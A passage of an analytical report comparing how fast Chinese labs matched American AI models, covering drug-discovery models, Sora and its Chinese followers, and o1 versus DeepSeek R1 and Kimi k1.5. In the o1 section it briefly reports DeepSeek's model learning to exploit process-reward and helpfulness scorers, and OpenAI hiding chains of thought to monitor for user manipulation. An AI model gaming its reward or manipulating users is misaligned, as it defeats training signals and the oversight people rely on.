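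Five months later, *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026), from Aureka AI Research, introduced an open model called OpenDDE and claimed "IsoDDE-level" accuracy in its summary. The paper is more cautious in its discussion of scaling, where it acknowledges that a gap to IsoDDE remains. The title page doesn't give the team's location, so it would be unsafe to count OpenDDE as a Chinese match.

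Aureka built OpenDDE without needing to discover Isomorphic's method. It tripled the width of one of AlphaFold 3's main components, which made that component take about nine times as much compute to run, and did most of the training on 400 GPUs. The training data came from public sources, including collections prepared by the OpenFold3 and Protenix teams. On 164 recent antibody complexes, OpenDDE passed the DockQ threshold for 66.4% of the contacts, compared with 50.0% for Protenix-v1, which ByteDance had released five days before IsoDDE's announcement, and 25.0% for Boltz-1.

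Nobody outside Isomorphic can run IsoDDE on the same complexes, so outsiders can't measure whether a Chinese model has matched it. The researcher amorehead objected in *Introducing IsoDDE, ready or not* that this lack of access made the company's results impossible to verify. Isomorphic Labs (2026) still described the system as proprietary in November 2026, when it raised $5 billion.

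## Sora: a video model shown with few technical details

On 15 February 2024, OpenAI showed Sora, a model that turns a written description into a video. It could make clips of up to a minute, while most earlier models stopped at about four seconds. OpenAI described the general design but left out the details, and did not release the model to the public until that December. By then several Chinese companies had video generators. The best known of these appeared four months after OpenAI showed Sora and six months before OpenAI released it.

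### How a diffusion transformer makes a video

Sora is a diffusion model, like the part of AlphaFold 3 that places atoms. Peebles and Xie (2022), in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, set out the standard version for images. In training, the developer takes a real picture, x₀, and mixes in random noise, ε:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ × x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) × ε

The number ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step t increases, so later steps contain less picture and more noise. The network takes the mixture as input and predicts the noise, and training reduces the squared error of its prediction. Suppose ᾱₜ is 0.64, one value in the picture is 1.0 and the noise added to it is −0.5. The mixture is 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0.5. If the network correctly predicts −0.5, rearranging the formula recovers the original 1.0.

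When the trained model turns noise into a picture, a text description or a category such as "dog" steers each step. The model makes one guess with the description and one without, then exaggerates the difference:

guess used = guess without text + s × (guess with text − guess without text)

When s is above 1, the picture follows the description more closely.

Working on raw pixels would take too much computation, so a separate network first compresses the picture. In Peebles and Xie's main experiments, it turned a 256 × 256 pixel image into a 32 × 32 grid with four numbers in each cell, a 48-fold reduction. They cut the grid into square patches and treated each patch as a token. Patches two cells wide give 16 × 16 = 256 tokens, and patches four cells wide give 64. A transformer processes these tokens much as a language model processes words, and a decoder then turns the cleaned-up grid back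 into pixels.

Sora applies the same idea to video. Its compression network shrinks a clip in both time and space, and each "spacetime" patch covers a small area over a short period. Attention can therefore connect a face in the first second with the same face in the tenth, which helps keep the face consistent. Sora treats an image as a video with one frame, so it can learn from both images and videos.

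### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) names all these components, but warns that "model and implementation details are not included". A follower still had a lot to find:

| Part of the recipe | What OpenAI disclosed | What a follower still had to find |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | A network shrinks videos in space and time | How much to shrink them, and how to train the network |
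| Data | Videos and images, kept at their original shapes and lengths | Sources, quantity and filtering |
| Captions | A captioning model describes every training video, and GPT expands users' short prompts | The captioning model |
| Scale | Quality improves markedly with more training compute | The size of the model and the amount of compute |

The degree of compression matters because it sets the number of tokens. A 10-second clip at 24 frames a second has 240 frames. If the network shrinks the clip fourfold in time and eightfold in height and width, as two Chinese models later did, and each patch is two cells wide and two high, a 1920 × 1080 clip becomes about 486,000 tokens. Without the compression in time, there would be 1.9 million tokens, and attention would take 16 times as much work. But a network that compresses too much loses detail that the decoder can't restore.

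OpenAI's evidence on scale was a set of sample videos made with increasing amounts of training compute, the largest 32 times the smallest. The videos clearly improve with more compute, but OpenAI didn't say how much it used. It did report that a version trained on videos cropped to squares sometimes left its subject partly out of the frame, and that training on videos in their original shapes reduced the problem.

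These disclosures fit grade 3, because OpenAI described several components but not how to build them. Access to Sora was more restricted than access to GPT-4, which anyone could pay to use. OpenAI's *Sora* page offered access only to safety testers and selected artists and filmmakers. Until December, rivals had only the published clips to learn from, so large-scale distillation can't explain the early Chinese models.

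### What was already public

Much of Sora's design came from two papers published in 2022, one American and one Chinese. Most image generators then used a U-Net, a network that repeatedly shrinks a picture and enlarges it again. In December 2022, Peebles and Xie replaced it with a transformer. They trained 12 models that used between 0.3 billion and about 119 billion operations per pass, and found that those that used more computation consistently made better images. They released code and gave the learning rate, batch size and other settings. William Peebles did the work as a Berkeley student during an internship at Meta, and later helped lead the Sora project.

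The Chinese paper, *All are Worth Words* (Bao, Nie and colleagues, 2022), had come out three months earlier and introduced a similar design called U-ViT. Bao and colleagues worked at Tsinghua University, Renmin University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. U-ViT also treats patches as tokens, but adds shortcuts that carry fine detail from early layers directly to late ones. Its best score on a standard image test was 2.29, against 2.27 for the American design (lower is better). Bao and colleagues also released their code.

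Neither paper dealt with video. According to *Generated Video Gets Real(er)*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, researchers had already built transformers for video, diffusion models for video and diffusion transformers for images, and Sora was an early combination of the three. It was not quite the first, because a team including Stanford and Google researchers had published W.A.L.T, a video model that put a transformer inside a diffusion model, in December 2023. OpenAI cited that work.

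In February 2024, outsiders mainly learned that the combination worked far better than expected when someone spent enough on it. That lesson spread widely, and a survey, *Generative Models* (2026), describes diffusion transformers and their variants as a dominant family of generative designs.

### Vidu and Kling

The Beijing start-up Shengshu and Tsinghua University announced Vidu in late April 2024, about ten weeks after Sora. Vidu's main network is U-ViT, and two of the researchers who developed U-ViT, Fan Bao and Jun Zhu, also worked on Vidu. *Vidu* (2024), the team's May paper, reports videos of up to 16 seconds at 1080p.

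The rest of Vidu's method seems to closely resemble OpenAI's. The team compressed videos in space and time, trained a captioning model to label all of them, and rewrote users' prompts before generating videos. It may have taken these steps from the Sora report, but OpenAI had already described the captioning method in its 2023 paper on the image generator DALL·E 3, which both teams cited. Vidu's central design clearly did not come from Sora, because the researchers had published it 17 months before OpenAI showed Sora.

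Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, followed with Kling on 6 June. TechNode (2024) reported the company's claim that Kling could make two-minute videos at 1080p. Kuaishou published few details. The Decoder described Kling as a diffusion transformer with attention across space and time, and LatestLY mentioned that it used Kuaishou's own compression network.

At first, people needed an invitation to test Kling through one of Kuaishou's apps, although many accounts date its public release to June. TechNode found it was still invitation-only in early July, when visitors to a Shanghai conference queued to try it. The version shown there made clips of up to 10 seconds. Kuaishou announced on 25 July that users worldwide could try a test version on the web. Kuaishou (2024) also announced an upgrade to the model that day.

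| Follower | Date in 2024 | Months after Sora's first showing (15 February) | Months before Sora's public release (9 December) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vidu announced, China | Late April | 2 | 7 |
| Google's Veo announced, US | 14 May | 3 | 7 |
| Kling opened by invitation, China | 6 June | 4 | 6 |
| Luma's Dream Machine opened, US | 12 June | 4 | 6 |
| Runway's Gen-3 Alpha announced, US | 17 June | 4 | 6 |
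| Kling opened worldwide, China | 25 July | 5 | 4–5 |

Kling came out 16 weeks after OpenAI first showed Sora and six months before Sora's public release. Kuaishou got a product to users first, but OpenAI already had a working model in February. Kuaishou's six-month lead mostly reflects OpenAI's decision to wait, which OpenAI attributed partly to safety testing, so it is weak evidence of which company mastered the technique first.

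American start-ups took about as long as Kuaishou to follow Sora. Sixteen weeks is a short time to design, train and launch a large video model, so some of these companies had probably begun before Sora appeared. By September, Zhipu, MiniMax and Alibaba also had video generators, according to the dates in *EchoTorrent* (2026). *Generative Video Takes Off*, another article in The Batch, noted that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, added two in October.

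### Were they as good as Sora?

Early claims that Chinese models matched Sora rested on little evidence. Vidu's paper calls the model "on par with Sora" in its summary, but compares the two on only two prompts, both from OpenAI's demonstrations. In the body, the team says only that the performance is comparable "to some extent", and admits that objects sometimes interact in physically impossible ways. A Beijing artist known as Guizang, who made many side-by-side comparisons of Kling and Sora, told MIT Technology Review's *China Report* that Kling simulated physics well but was weaker on composition and colour. Everyone making such comparisons had to use the Sora clips that OpenAI had chosen to publish.

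The advertised lengths were also hard to check. *The Dawn of Video Generation*, an October 2024 comparison of video models, mostly used four-second clips from Vidu and five-second clips from Kling 1.5. Sora Turbo, the faster version of Sora that OpenAI released that December, made clips of up to 20 seconds, down from the minute advertised for Sora.

VBench, an academic benchmark, gives a better comparison. It uses software to rate videos on 16 qualities, such as whether a person's appearance stays the same, whether motion is smooth and whether objects have the colours the prompt asked for. It then combines two averages:

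total = 0.8 × visual quality + 0.2 × agreement with the prompt

Sora scored 85.5 for quality and 79.4 for agreement, which gives 84.3. Alibaba's 2025 report on its Wan 2.1 model listed these totals:

| Model | Released | VBench total |
|---|---|---|
| Kling, China | July 2024 version | 81.9 |
| MiniMax Video-01, China | September 2024 | 83.4 |
| HunyuanVideo, China | December 2024 | 83.2 |
| Sora, US | December 2024 | 84.3 |
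| Wan 2.1 (14 billion parameters), China | February 2025 | 86.2 |

On this evidence, Kling did not match Sora when it opened worldwide. MiniMax came within a point of Sora about seven months after OpenAI first showed it, and Alibaba passed Sora after 12 months. These dates are uncertain because outsiders could test only the version of Sora released in December, which may have been better or worse than the one OpenAI showed in February. The software that scored the models also misses things that people notice.

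Human votes can capture what software misses. On the website Arena, formerly LMArena, people see two videos made from the same prompt and choose the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings, and the gap between two ratings gives the expected result of a contest:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena* (2026) rated the original Sora at 1071 in February 2026, below Kling 2.1, Wan 2.2 and HunyuanVideo 1.5. A model rated 100 points higher than another should win 64% of comparisons between them. Kling 2.1 came out in May 2025, 15 months after OpenAI first showed Sora. That is the latest plausible date for a Chinese lab to have matched Sora, since the rankings leave out Kling's 2024 models, some of which may also have been good enough.

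The measured lag is therefore between seven and 15 months, whereas Vidu's claim implies just over two. The lag is seven months only if a model one point below Sora counts as matching it.

### What later reports revealed about the recipe and its cost

Meta described its own video model, Movie Gen, in October 2024 and gave many of the kinds of details OpenAI had left out about Sora. An analysis also titled *Movie Gen* (2024) lists 30 billion parameters for Meta's model and "unknown" for Sora. Meta also said it trained the model on roughly 100 million videos and 1 billion images, using up to 6,144 Nvidia H100 chips, but it did not release the weights.

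Tencent did release them for HunyuanVideo, on 3 December 2024, six days before Sora opened to the public. The model had 13 billion parameters. Tencent's report gave the compression ratios used in the token calculation above, described how the team filtered and captioned its data, and set out the order of training, from still images to short, low-resolution clips and then to longer, sharper ones. Alibaba released Wan 2.1 in February 2025 with the same compression ratios. Its largest version had 14 billion parameters, while the smallest had 1.3 billion and could run on a good home graphics card.

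In March 2025, the Singapore company HPC-AI Tech released Open-Sora 2.0, a model with 11 billion parameters that it said it had trained for about $200,000. The model trailed Sora by 0.7 points on VBench, compared with 4.5 for the previous version. But the team began with the weights of FLUX, an open image generator, and reused Tencent's compression network. The $200,000 figure therefore shows how little it cost to come close to Sora once other companies had released the expensive parts, and we can't infer from it what OpenAI or Kuaishou spent.

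All these reports came out after Vidu and Kling, so they can't have helped either company build its first model, but they could have helped the developers of some models that later matched Sora on VBench or Arena. The 15-month figure in particular includes several months when a nearly complete recipe was public.

### Sora 2 and the rankings in 2026

OpenAI released Sora 2, which also generates speech and sound effects, on 30 September 2025. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) calls the first Sora "the GPT‑1 moment for video", comparing it to an early language model. OpenAI again withheld the recipe but let the public use the model from the start, which puts Sora 2 at grade 4.

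Chinese companies matched Sora 2 faster than they had matched the original Sora. Alibaba released Wan 2.6 in December 2025. In Arena's ratings for March 2026, Wan 2.6 had 1347 points and the standard Sora 2 had 1342, a difference well within the margins of error (CodeSOTA (2026) identifies the Alibaba model). For videos with sound, the testing firm Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, which is based on votes, put Wan 2.6 about 50 points below Sora 2. The first Chinese model to equal Sora 2 there was Vidu Q3 Pro, from January 2026. The lag is therefore between two and a half and four months, depending on the ranking.

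OpenAI then left the market, closing the Sora app on 26 April 2026 and ending sales of developer access on 24 September, according to Pinggy's *AI video generation*. Constantin's *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (2026) attributed the decision to the amount of compute Sora used. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* also said the company was cutting "server-intensive" side projects, but reported that it was planning a return. Sora's fall down the rankings therefore partly reflects OpenAI's priorities. Google became the main American competitor.

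The lead has changed hands twice since the end of 2025, as four sets of Arena ratings show. LMArena's *Text-to-Video Arena* (2025) supplies the first, and Arena (2026) the later ones, from March, May and December:

| Date | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Expected wins for the American model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | Google, 1383 | Alibaba, 1290 | 63% |
| 6 March 2026 | Google's Veo 3.1, 1381 | Alibaba's Wan 2.6, 1347 | 55% |
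| 12 May 2026 | Google, 1372 | ByteDance's Seedance 2.0, 1457 | 38% |
| 1 December 2026 | Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, 1541 | Kuaishou's Kling 4.0, 1505 | 55% |

How Chinese video models rank at a given date depends on the leaderboard. Google still led on Arena in mid-February 2026, but Asia Society's *Cinematic Sovereignty* noted that five of the top ten text-to-video models on Artificial Analysis's list were Chinese at that time. By December, Kling 4.0, two versions of Seedance and Wan 3.0 were in Arena's top eight, and the original Sora was 48th of 51.

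Chinese companies have also become more secretive as their models have improved. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reports that ByteDance did not disclose Seedance 2.0's architecture, size, training data or training methods. Alibaba stopped releasing the weights of its Wan models after version 2.2, according to Pinggy. MiniMax still released the weights of its H3 model, which led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)* ranking in late 2026, but the licence excludes users in the United States, the European Union, Britain and South Korea.

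Seedance 2.0 therefore provides a small test of the reverse case, in which an American company follows a Chinese one. ByteDance introduced it in February 2026, and Google introduced Gemini Omni Flash in May. In Arena's December ratings, Google's model has 1511 points and Seedance 2.0 has 1480, so Google took about three months to surpass a model whose recipe it had never seen. Kuaishou then took until November, between five and six months, to roughly match that first version of Gemini Omni.

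## OpenAI's o1: a reasoning model with a hidden recipe

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length in writing before it answers. OpenAI named the central idea behind the training but withheld the recipe. DeepSeek showed a similar model 69 days later, and 130 days after o1's announcement both DeepSeek and Moonshot claimed to have matched it in mathematics. Estimates of the lag based on outside tests range from 130 days to more than 11 months.

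### What OpenAI revealed and what it hid

A model's chain of thought is the working it writes out before its answer. By 2022, researchers had found that language models solve more maths problems when prompted to write intermediate steps. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that introduced o1, explains that the company used reinforcement learning to train the model to write better chains of thought. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and becomes more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that earned a reward.

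The post included two charts of o1's accuracy on AIME, a 15-question exam for the best high-school mathematicians in the United States. Accuracy rose steadily as OpenAI did more reinforcement learning, and it also rose as the model spent longer on each problem. OpenAI didn't say how much compute either improvement took.

o1 did much better than GPT-4o on math and science tests. GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the 2024 AIME problems on a single try. o1-preview, an early version that OpenAI released on the day of the announcement, solved 44.6%, and the full o1 solved 74.4%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the three models scored 50.6%, 73.3% and 77.3%.

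OpenAI didn't disclose the algorithm, the exact rewards, the training problems or which model it had started from. In the introduction to o1's system card, OpenAI (2024) again mentioned only large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought. Users couldn't read the raw chains either, only a model-generated summary. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, found it frustrating that developers had to pay for reasoning tokens they couldn't see.

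OpenAI gave several reasons for hiding the chains of thought. It wanted to be able to monitor them, for instance for signs that a model was manipulating a user. It thought this would work only if it left the chains unaltered and did not train the model to make them acceptable, which meant they might contain things that OpenAI did not want users to see. The company also cited user experience and competitive advantage. It gave no reason for withholding the algorithm or the data.

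A later DeepSeek experiment suggests that hiding o1's raw chains of thought gave OpenAI a considerable competitive advantage. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports training the same 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model in two ways. The model solved 47.0% of the AIME problems after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and 72.6% when trained instead on 800,000 examples generated with R1, whose chains of thought anyone can read. A rival with access to o1's raw chains could have trained a model on them in the same way.

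OpenAI sold access to o1 but withheld the recipe, so the model is grade 4 on the disclosure scale. It comes close to grade 3 because OpenAI gave a real clue by naming reinforcement learning as the source of the improvement. Followers could use o1-preview from the first day but had to wait until December for the full model.

### Clues that were already public

OpenAI had published related work before it became secretive about reasoning. In a 2023 paper, its researchers compared outcome rewards, which depend only on a model's final answer to a maths problem, with process rewards, which score each step. The researchers favoured process rewards and released a large collection of steps that people had marked as right or wrong.

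OpenAI also hired Noam Brown, who had built programs that play poker and the board game Diplomacy. In public talks, he stressed how much his poker programs improved when they had more time to plan each move. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) noted in the SemiAnalysis article *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the process-reward paper and Brown's hiring both pointed towards reasoning. They added that by mid-2024 every major lab was publishing research on giving models more compute when they answer.

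DeepSeek already had the algorithm it would use for R1 when OpenAI announced o1. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), published seven months earlier, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a less compute-intensive form of reinforcement learning. GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on the MATH benchmark from 46.8% to 51.7%, a useful gain but much smaller than the jump from GPT-4o to o1. DeepSeek may have learned from OpenAI's announcement mainly that the same general approach could produce much larger gains.

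Some of the clues were misleading. A team that knew about process rewards and Brown's game-playing programs might reasonably guess that o1 searched through many possible lines of reasoning and scored each step. OpenAI's post could have encouraged this guess by reporting that o1 reached 93% on AIME when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 of its answers. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that people became obsessed with the chart of thinking time. He considered the training chart more fundamental, because anyone can make a model spend longer on a problem, for example by adding a search.

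### The cost of not knowing

A team led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University began trying to reconstruct o1's method as soon as OpenAI announced it. *O1 Replication Journey* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) documents the team's first four weeks, including its guesses. The main evidence was eight chains of thought that OpenAI had published as examples. The team counted the tokens and lines in each, and tracked words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which suggested that the model was reconsidering a step. Two doctoral students in mathematics also traced how o1 had worked through a problem.

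From this the team concluded that it needed training examples with wrong turns and corrections. It considered four ways to make them:

- build a tree of possible steps, score each one with a process reward, and turn the search into a single text that includes some of the mistakes;
- let a model decide for itself whether to continue, reflect or go back;
- have one model reason while another criticises it;
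- ask people to write down everything they think while solving a problem.

In an early experiment, Qin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on just 327 examples that included the detours. It scored about 8 percentage points higher on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, than the same model trained on direct solutions. They called this approach the most crucial part of o1 they had decoded so far, but admitted they lacked the evidence to confirm how o1 worked. DeepSeek later found that a strong model could develop the same habits through reinforcement learning, without such examples.

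By November, the team had found an easier route, distillation. Part 2 of *O1 Replication Journey* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes how they used o1 itself to produce the long solutions. They had to word their prompts carefully because OpenAI hid the raw chains. They then trained a 72-billion-parameter Alibaba maths model on tens of thousands of these solutions. It solved 13 of 30 AIME problems, compared with 12 for o1-preview and 21 for o1-mini, a smaller model in the o1 series.

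A one-problem lead over o1-preview is too small to mean much, but the experiment was done within 71 days of o1's announcement and used only standard training methods. Huang and colleagues were uneasy about their success, warning that distillation limits a follower to the abilities of the model it copies and that researchers who rely on it may stop looking for new methods. They also wrote that undisclosed distillation was widespread among attempts to replicate o1.

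Outsiders could rarely check, because most of the followers were secretive too. Huang and colleagues scored seven replication attempts out of 100 for transparency. Their own two reports got 76 and 79. DeepSeek's R1-Lite-Preview got 20, all for how DeepSeek reported its tests, and Moonshot's k0-math got 16. A lab trying to catch up in November 2024 could therefore learn little from the companies just ahead of it.

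DeepSeek made false starts too. Guo and colleagues tried process rewards, which score each step of a model's reasoning, and ran into three problems. It was hard to define a single step in general reasoning, and hard to judge whether a step was correct. The model also learned to exploit weaknesses in the scoring system, which then had to be retrained, and this complicated the rest of the training.

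DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search, the method DeepMind's AlphaGo used to explore moves in the board game Go. A model writing text has far more possible continuations than a Go player has moves, so DeepSeek limited how far the search could expand from each point. The model could then get stuck on mediocre solutions. The search also needed a second model to judge unfinished answers, and DeepSeek struggled to train a good one.

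A lab could also easily have abandoned the right method after testing it on too small a model. DeepSeek's early experiments used models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which failed to improve meaningfully on AIME and tended to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. Reinforcement learning began to produce large gains only when the team moved to models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters.

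OpenAI could have spared its followers much of this work by stating what it rewarded in training and how large a model the method needed. It is unclear how many weeks that would have saved. But the dead ends show that even after OpenAI announced the capability and named the broad method, followers still faced choices that took a lot of work to settle.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek began with an experiment called R1-Zero, in which it applied reinforcement learning directly to V3-Base, the version of its V3 model that had learned to predict text but not to follow instructions. It used problems whose answers a program could check. For a maths problem, a correct final answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned 0. The model also earned a reward for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format, but DeepSeek did not score the reasoning itself.

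For each problem, the model wrote a group of 16 answers. GRPO compares each answer with the rest of its group by calculating an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, ignoring the format reward. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the four correct answers more likely and those in the 12 wrong answers less likely.

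If only one of the 16 answers is correct, its advantage rises to 3.87, so a rare success has a stronger effect. If all are correct or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the comparison. The method therefore needs problems that the model sometimes solves, which is one reason to start with a strong model.

GRPO also limits how much each update can change the model, and penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference copy. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so the model could still change a great deal over a long training run.

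The usual alternative, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second model, typically of similar size, to predict the reward. GRPO saves memory by using the group's average instead. But when DeepSeek compared the two on a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO performed nearly as well as GRPO after careful tuning. Lambert judged that the rewards and data mattered most, and that many of the smaller details were interchangeable. So a lab trying to match o1 probably didn't need to discover the exact algorithm OpenAI withheld.

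Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore built R1 in four further stages:

1. **Starting examples.** DeepSeek collected thousands of R1-Zero's correct solutions, used V3 and human annotators to make them more readable, and trained V3-Base on the results.
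2. **Reinforcement learning on reasoning.** This repeated the R1-Zero method with an extra reward for staying in one language, equal to the share of words in that language.
3. **A broader set of examples.** DeepSeek generated many new solutions, kept the good ones and added general material such as writing tasks. It then trained V3-Base afresh on about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others.
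4. **Reinforcement learning on everything.** This stage combined checkable problems with general requests, for which other models scored how helpful and harmless the answers were. DeepSeek used those scores only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because the model learned to exploit them if training went on too long.

Guo and colleagues tested the model after each stage. AlpacaEval, in the last column, measures how often a judge model prefers the tested model's answers on general requests.

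| Version | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 24.7% |
| After stage 1 | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| After stage 2 | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| After stage 3 | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| After stage 4 (R1) | 79.8% | 87.6% |

Nearly all of R1's mathematical ability was already present in R1-Zero, and the four stages mainly made the model pleasant to use. The method that o1's followers most needed to find was therefore quite simple. They had to take a large model, reward it for correct answers and keep training. OpenAI had disclosed roughly half of this by saying that it used reinforcement learning, but followers couldn't tell which of the many possible versions would work.

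An expanded version of DeepSeek's paper fills some of the gaps that Lambert complained about in January. It describes the training software and lists about 80,000 reasoning problems by type, a third of them in mathematics. It also reports that training on 512 Nvidia H800 chips took about 198 hours for R1-Zero and about 80 hours for R1. At $2 per chip-hour, the total cost was $294,000, which includes creating the examples but not V3-Base or the failed experiments.

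The final runs thus took less than 12 of the 130 days between o1's announcement and R1's release. DeepSeek presumably spent much of the rest finding the method, testing it and preparing data. But the lag also depended on when the underlying model, V3-Base, was ready. DeepSeek released V3 only the month before R1, and could not have built this version of R1 without it, even with OpenAI's complete recipe in September.

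### Kimi k1.5

Moonshot announced Kimi k1.5 on 20 January 2025, the same day that DeepSeek released R1. Moonshot's technical report describes a similar approach. The company first trained the model on a small set of long worked solutions, then used reinforcement learning with rewards based mainly on the final answer. Like DeepSeek, it compared each answer's reward with the average for its group and used no tree search, process rewards or second model to predict the reward.

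Kimi k1.5 also differed in several ways. It could reason about images as well as text. During training, Moonshot let it write up to 128,000 tokens and reused parts of earlier attempts to avoid generating every long answer from scratch. Moonshot also rewarded shorter correct answers more than longer ones, to discourage unnecessary reasoning. It published the method but not the weights, so fewer outsiders could test the model.

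DeepSeek and Moonshot published their papers on the same day, so neither could have copied the other's. They may have drawn on the same rumours and earlier research, and both had shown less capable reasoning models in November. Still, two companies had settled on much the same simple recipe within 130 days, so it can't have been very hard for a well-staffed lab to find once OpenAI had shown that something like it worked.

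### How many days did it take?

DeepSeek showed R1-Lite-Preview on 20 November 2024, 69 days after OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September. Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview followed on 28 November, after 77 days. Most of the scores below come from the developers. The o1 scores in the fourth row are for the 17 December version, which DeepSeek used for its comparison.

| Model | Days after 12 September 2024 | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
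|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, US | 0 | 44.6% | 85.5% | 73.3% |
| R1-Lite-Preview, China | 69 | 52.5% | 91.6% | 58.5% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, China | 77 | 50.0% | 90.6% | 54.5% |
| o1, US | 96 | 79.2% | 96.4% | 75.7% |
| Kimi k1.5, China | 130 | 77.5% | 96.2% | Not compared |
| R1, China | 130 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |

Both November models beat o1-preview in mathematics but trailed it in science, R1-Lite-Preview by about 15 points and QwQ-32B-Preview by about 19. DeepSeek caught up with o1-preview on AIME in 69 days, but even R1 had not quite caught up on GPQA Diamond after 130 days.

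The claim that R1 matched the full o1 is stronger, but it also depends on the subject. DeepSeek took most of o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing the model from mainland China. R1 was level with o1 in mathematics and programming contests, but behind on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge (30.1% to 47.0%), and on Aider's code-editing test (53.3% to 61.7%). On the 2025 AIME, which took place after R1's training, o1 solved 80% of the problems and R1 75%, a difference of less than one question.

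Human voters also rated the two models about equally. On 24 January 2025, R1 shared first place with o1 and an experimental Google model on Chatbot Arena, the text version of the Arena rankings, after an adjustment for the length and style of answers. This was an early result, four days after R1's release. By then, OpenAI had already announced o3, and Lambert thought this probably put OpenAI ahead again.

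Broader tests give a longer lag. Cloutier and colleagues combined results on several benchmarks, most of which they ran themselves, including AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of obscure expert-level questions. R1 trailed the leading closed model by 12.1 points on their scale. The first open model to close that gap was R1-0528, an updated version that DeepSeek released on 28 May 2025, 258 days after o1-preview. They looked for a match only among models with open weights, so a closed Chinese model could have caught up earlier.

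The lag was even longer on less familiar work. In August 2025, 11 months after o1-preview's release, no open model had reached o1's level on a set of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks. Each task required a model to study some data, write a program and improve it over five attempts. R1-0528 did better than the original R1 but fell short of o1. Several other Chinese models, including Kimi K2, had only roughly caught up with DeepSeek.

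| Standard for a match | First Chinese model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Better than o1-preview on AIME, by the developer's own scores | R1-Lite-Preview | 69 days |
| Level with o1 in mathematics, by the developers' own scores | R1 and Kimi k1.5 | 130 days |
| Level with o1 in human votes | R1 | 130 days |
| Level with o1-preview on SemiAnalysis's combined tests | R1-0528 | 258 days |
| Level with o1 on unusual machine-learning tasks | None by August 2025 | More than 11 months |

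These results are compatible because DeepSeek and Moonshot quickly reproduced the central technique and used it on problems with checkable answers, where it works best. They took longer to match the knowledge and general competence of OpenAI's model, which also depend on the underlying model and the rest of its training. The better estimate of how long it took to reproduce the hidden technique at full strength is 130 days, and the better estimate of how long it took to produce a broadly comparable open model is 258 days.

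### American followers and computing power

Other American companies weren't obviously faster than Chinese labs, even though several had far more chips. Google released its first reasoning model, the experimental Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, on 19 December 2024, 98 days after o1-preview. That was a month after DeepSeek's preview and a month before R1. Google's stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro followed in March 2025. Anthropic released its first model with extended reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 24 February 2025, 165 days after o1-preview.

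Release dates may not show how soon these companies had the technique working. Epoch AI repeated hearsay that Anthropic had reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. Its writer found this believable but offered no further evidence. If the report is true, Anthropic waited another five months to release a model, so the time between releases is a poor measure of how long the technique took to learn. Epoch AI also pointed out that OpenAI had probably finished developing o1 some time before announcing it.

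A very fast reproduction at Anthropic would also be hard to interpret, because its researchers might have heard about the method by word of mouth or already been close to finding it. The public dates alone do not indicate that Chinese labs were at a disadvantage.

DeepSeek's R1 closely matched o1 in mathematics despite being trained with less compute. Epoch AI estimated that o1 took about 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train, ten times as many as R1. Epoch AI called the o1 figure speculative because it rests on the assumptions that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for the reasoning training. If those assumptions are right, most of the tenfold difference comes from training the underlying models, so the estimate does not show that DeepSeek's reasoning training was ten times more efficient than OpenAI's.

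### Did DeepSeek train on OpenAI's outputs?

If DeepSeek had copied o1's answers on a large scale, R1's 130-day lag would be weak evidence about how quickly a lab can rediscover a hidden method. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of such copying. Guo and colleagues addressed part of the question in the expanded version of their paper.

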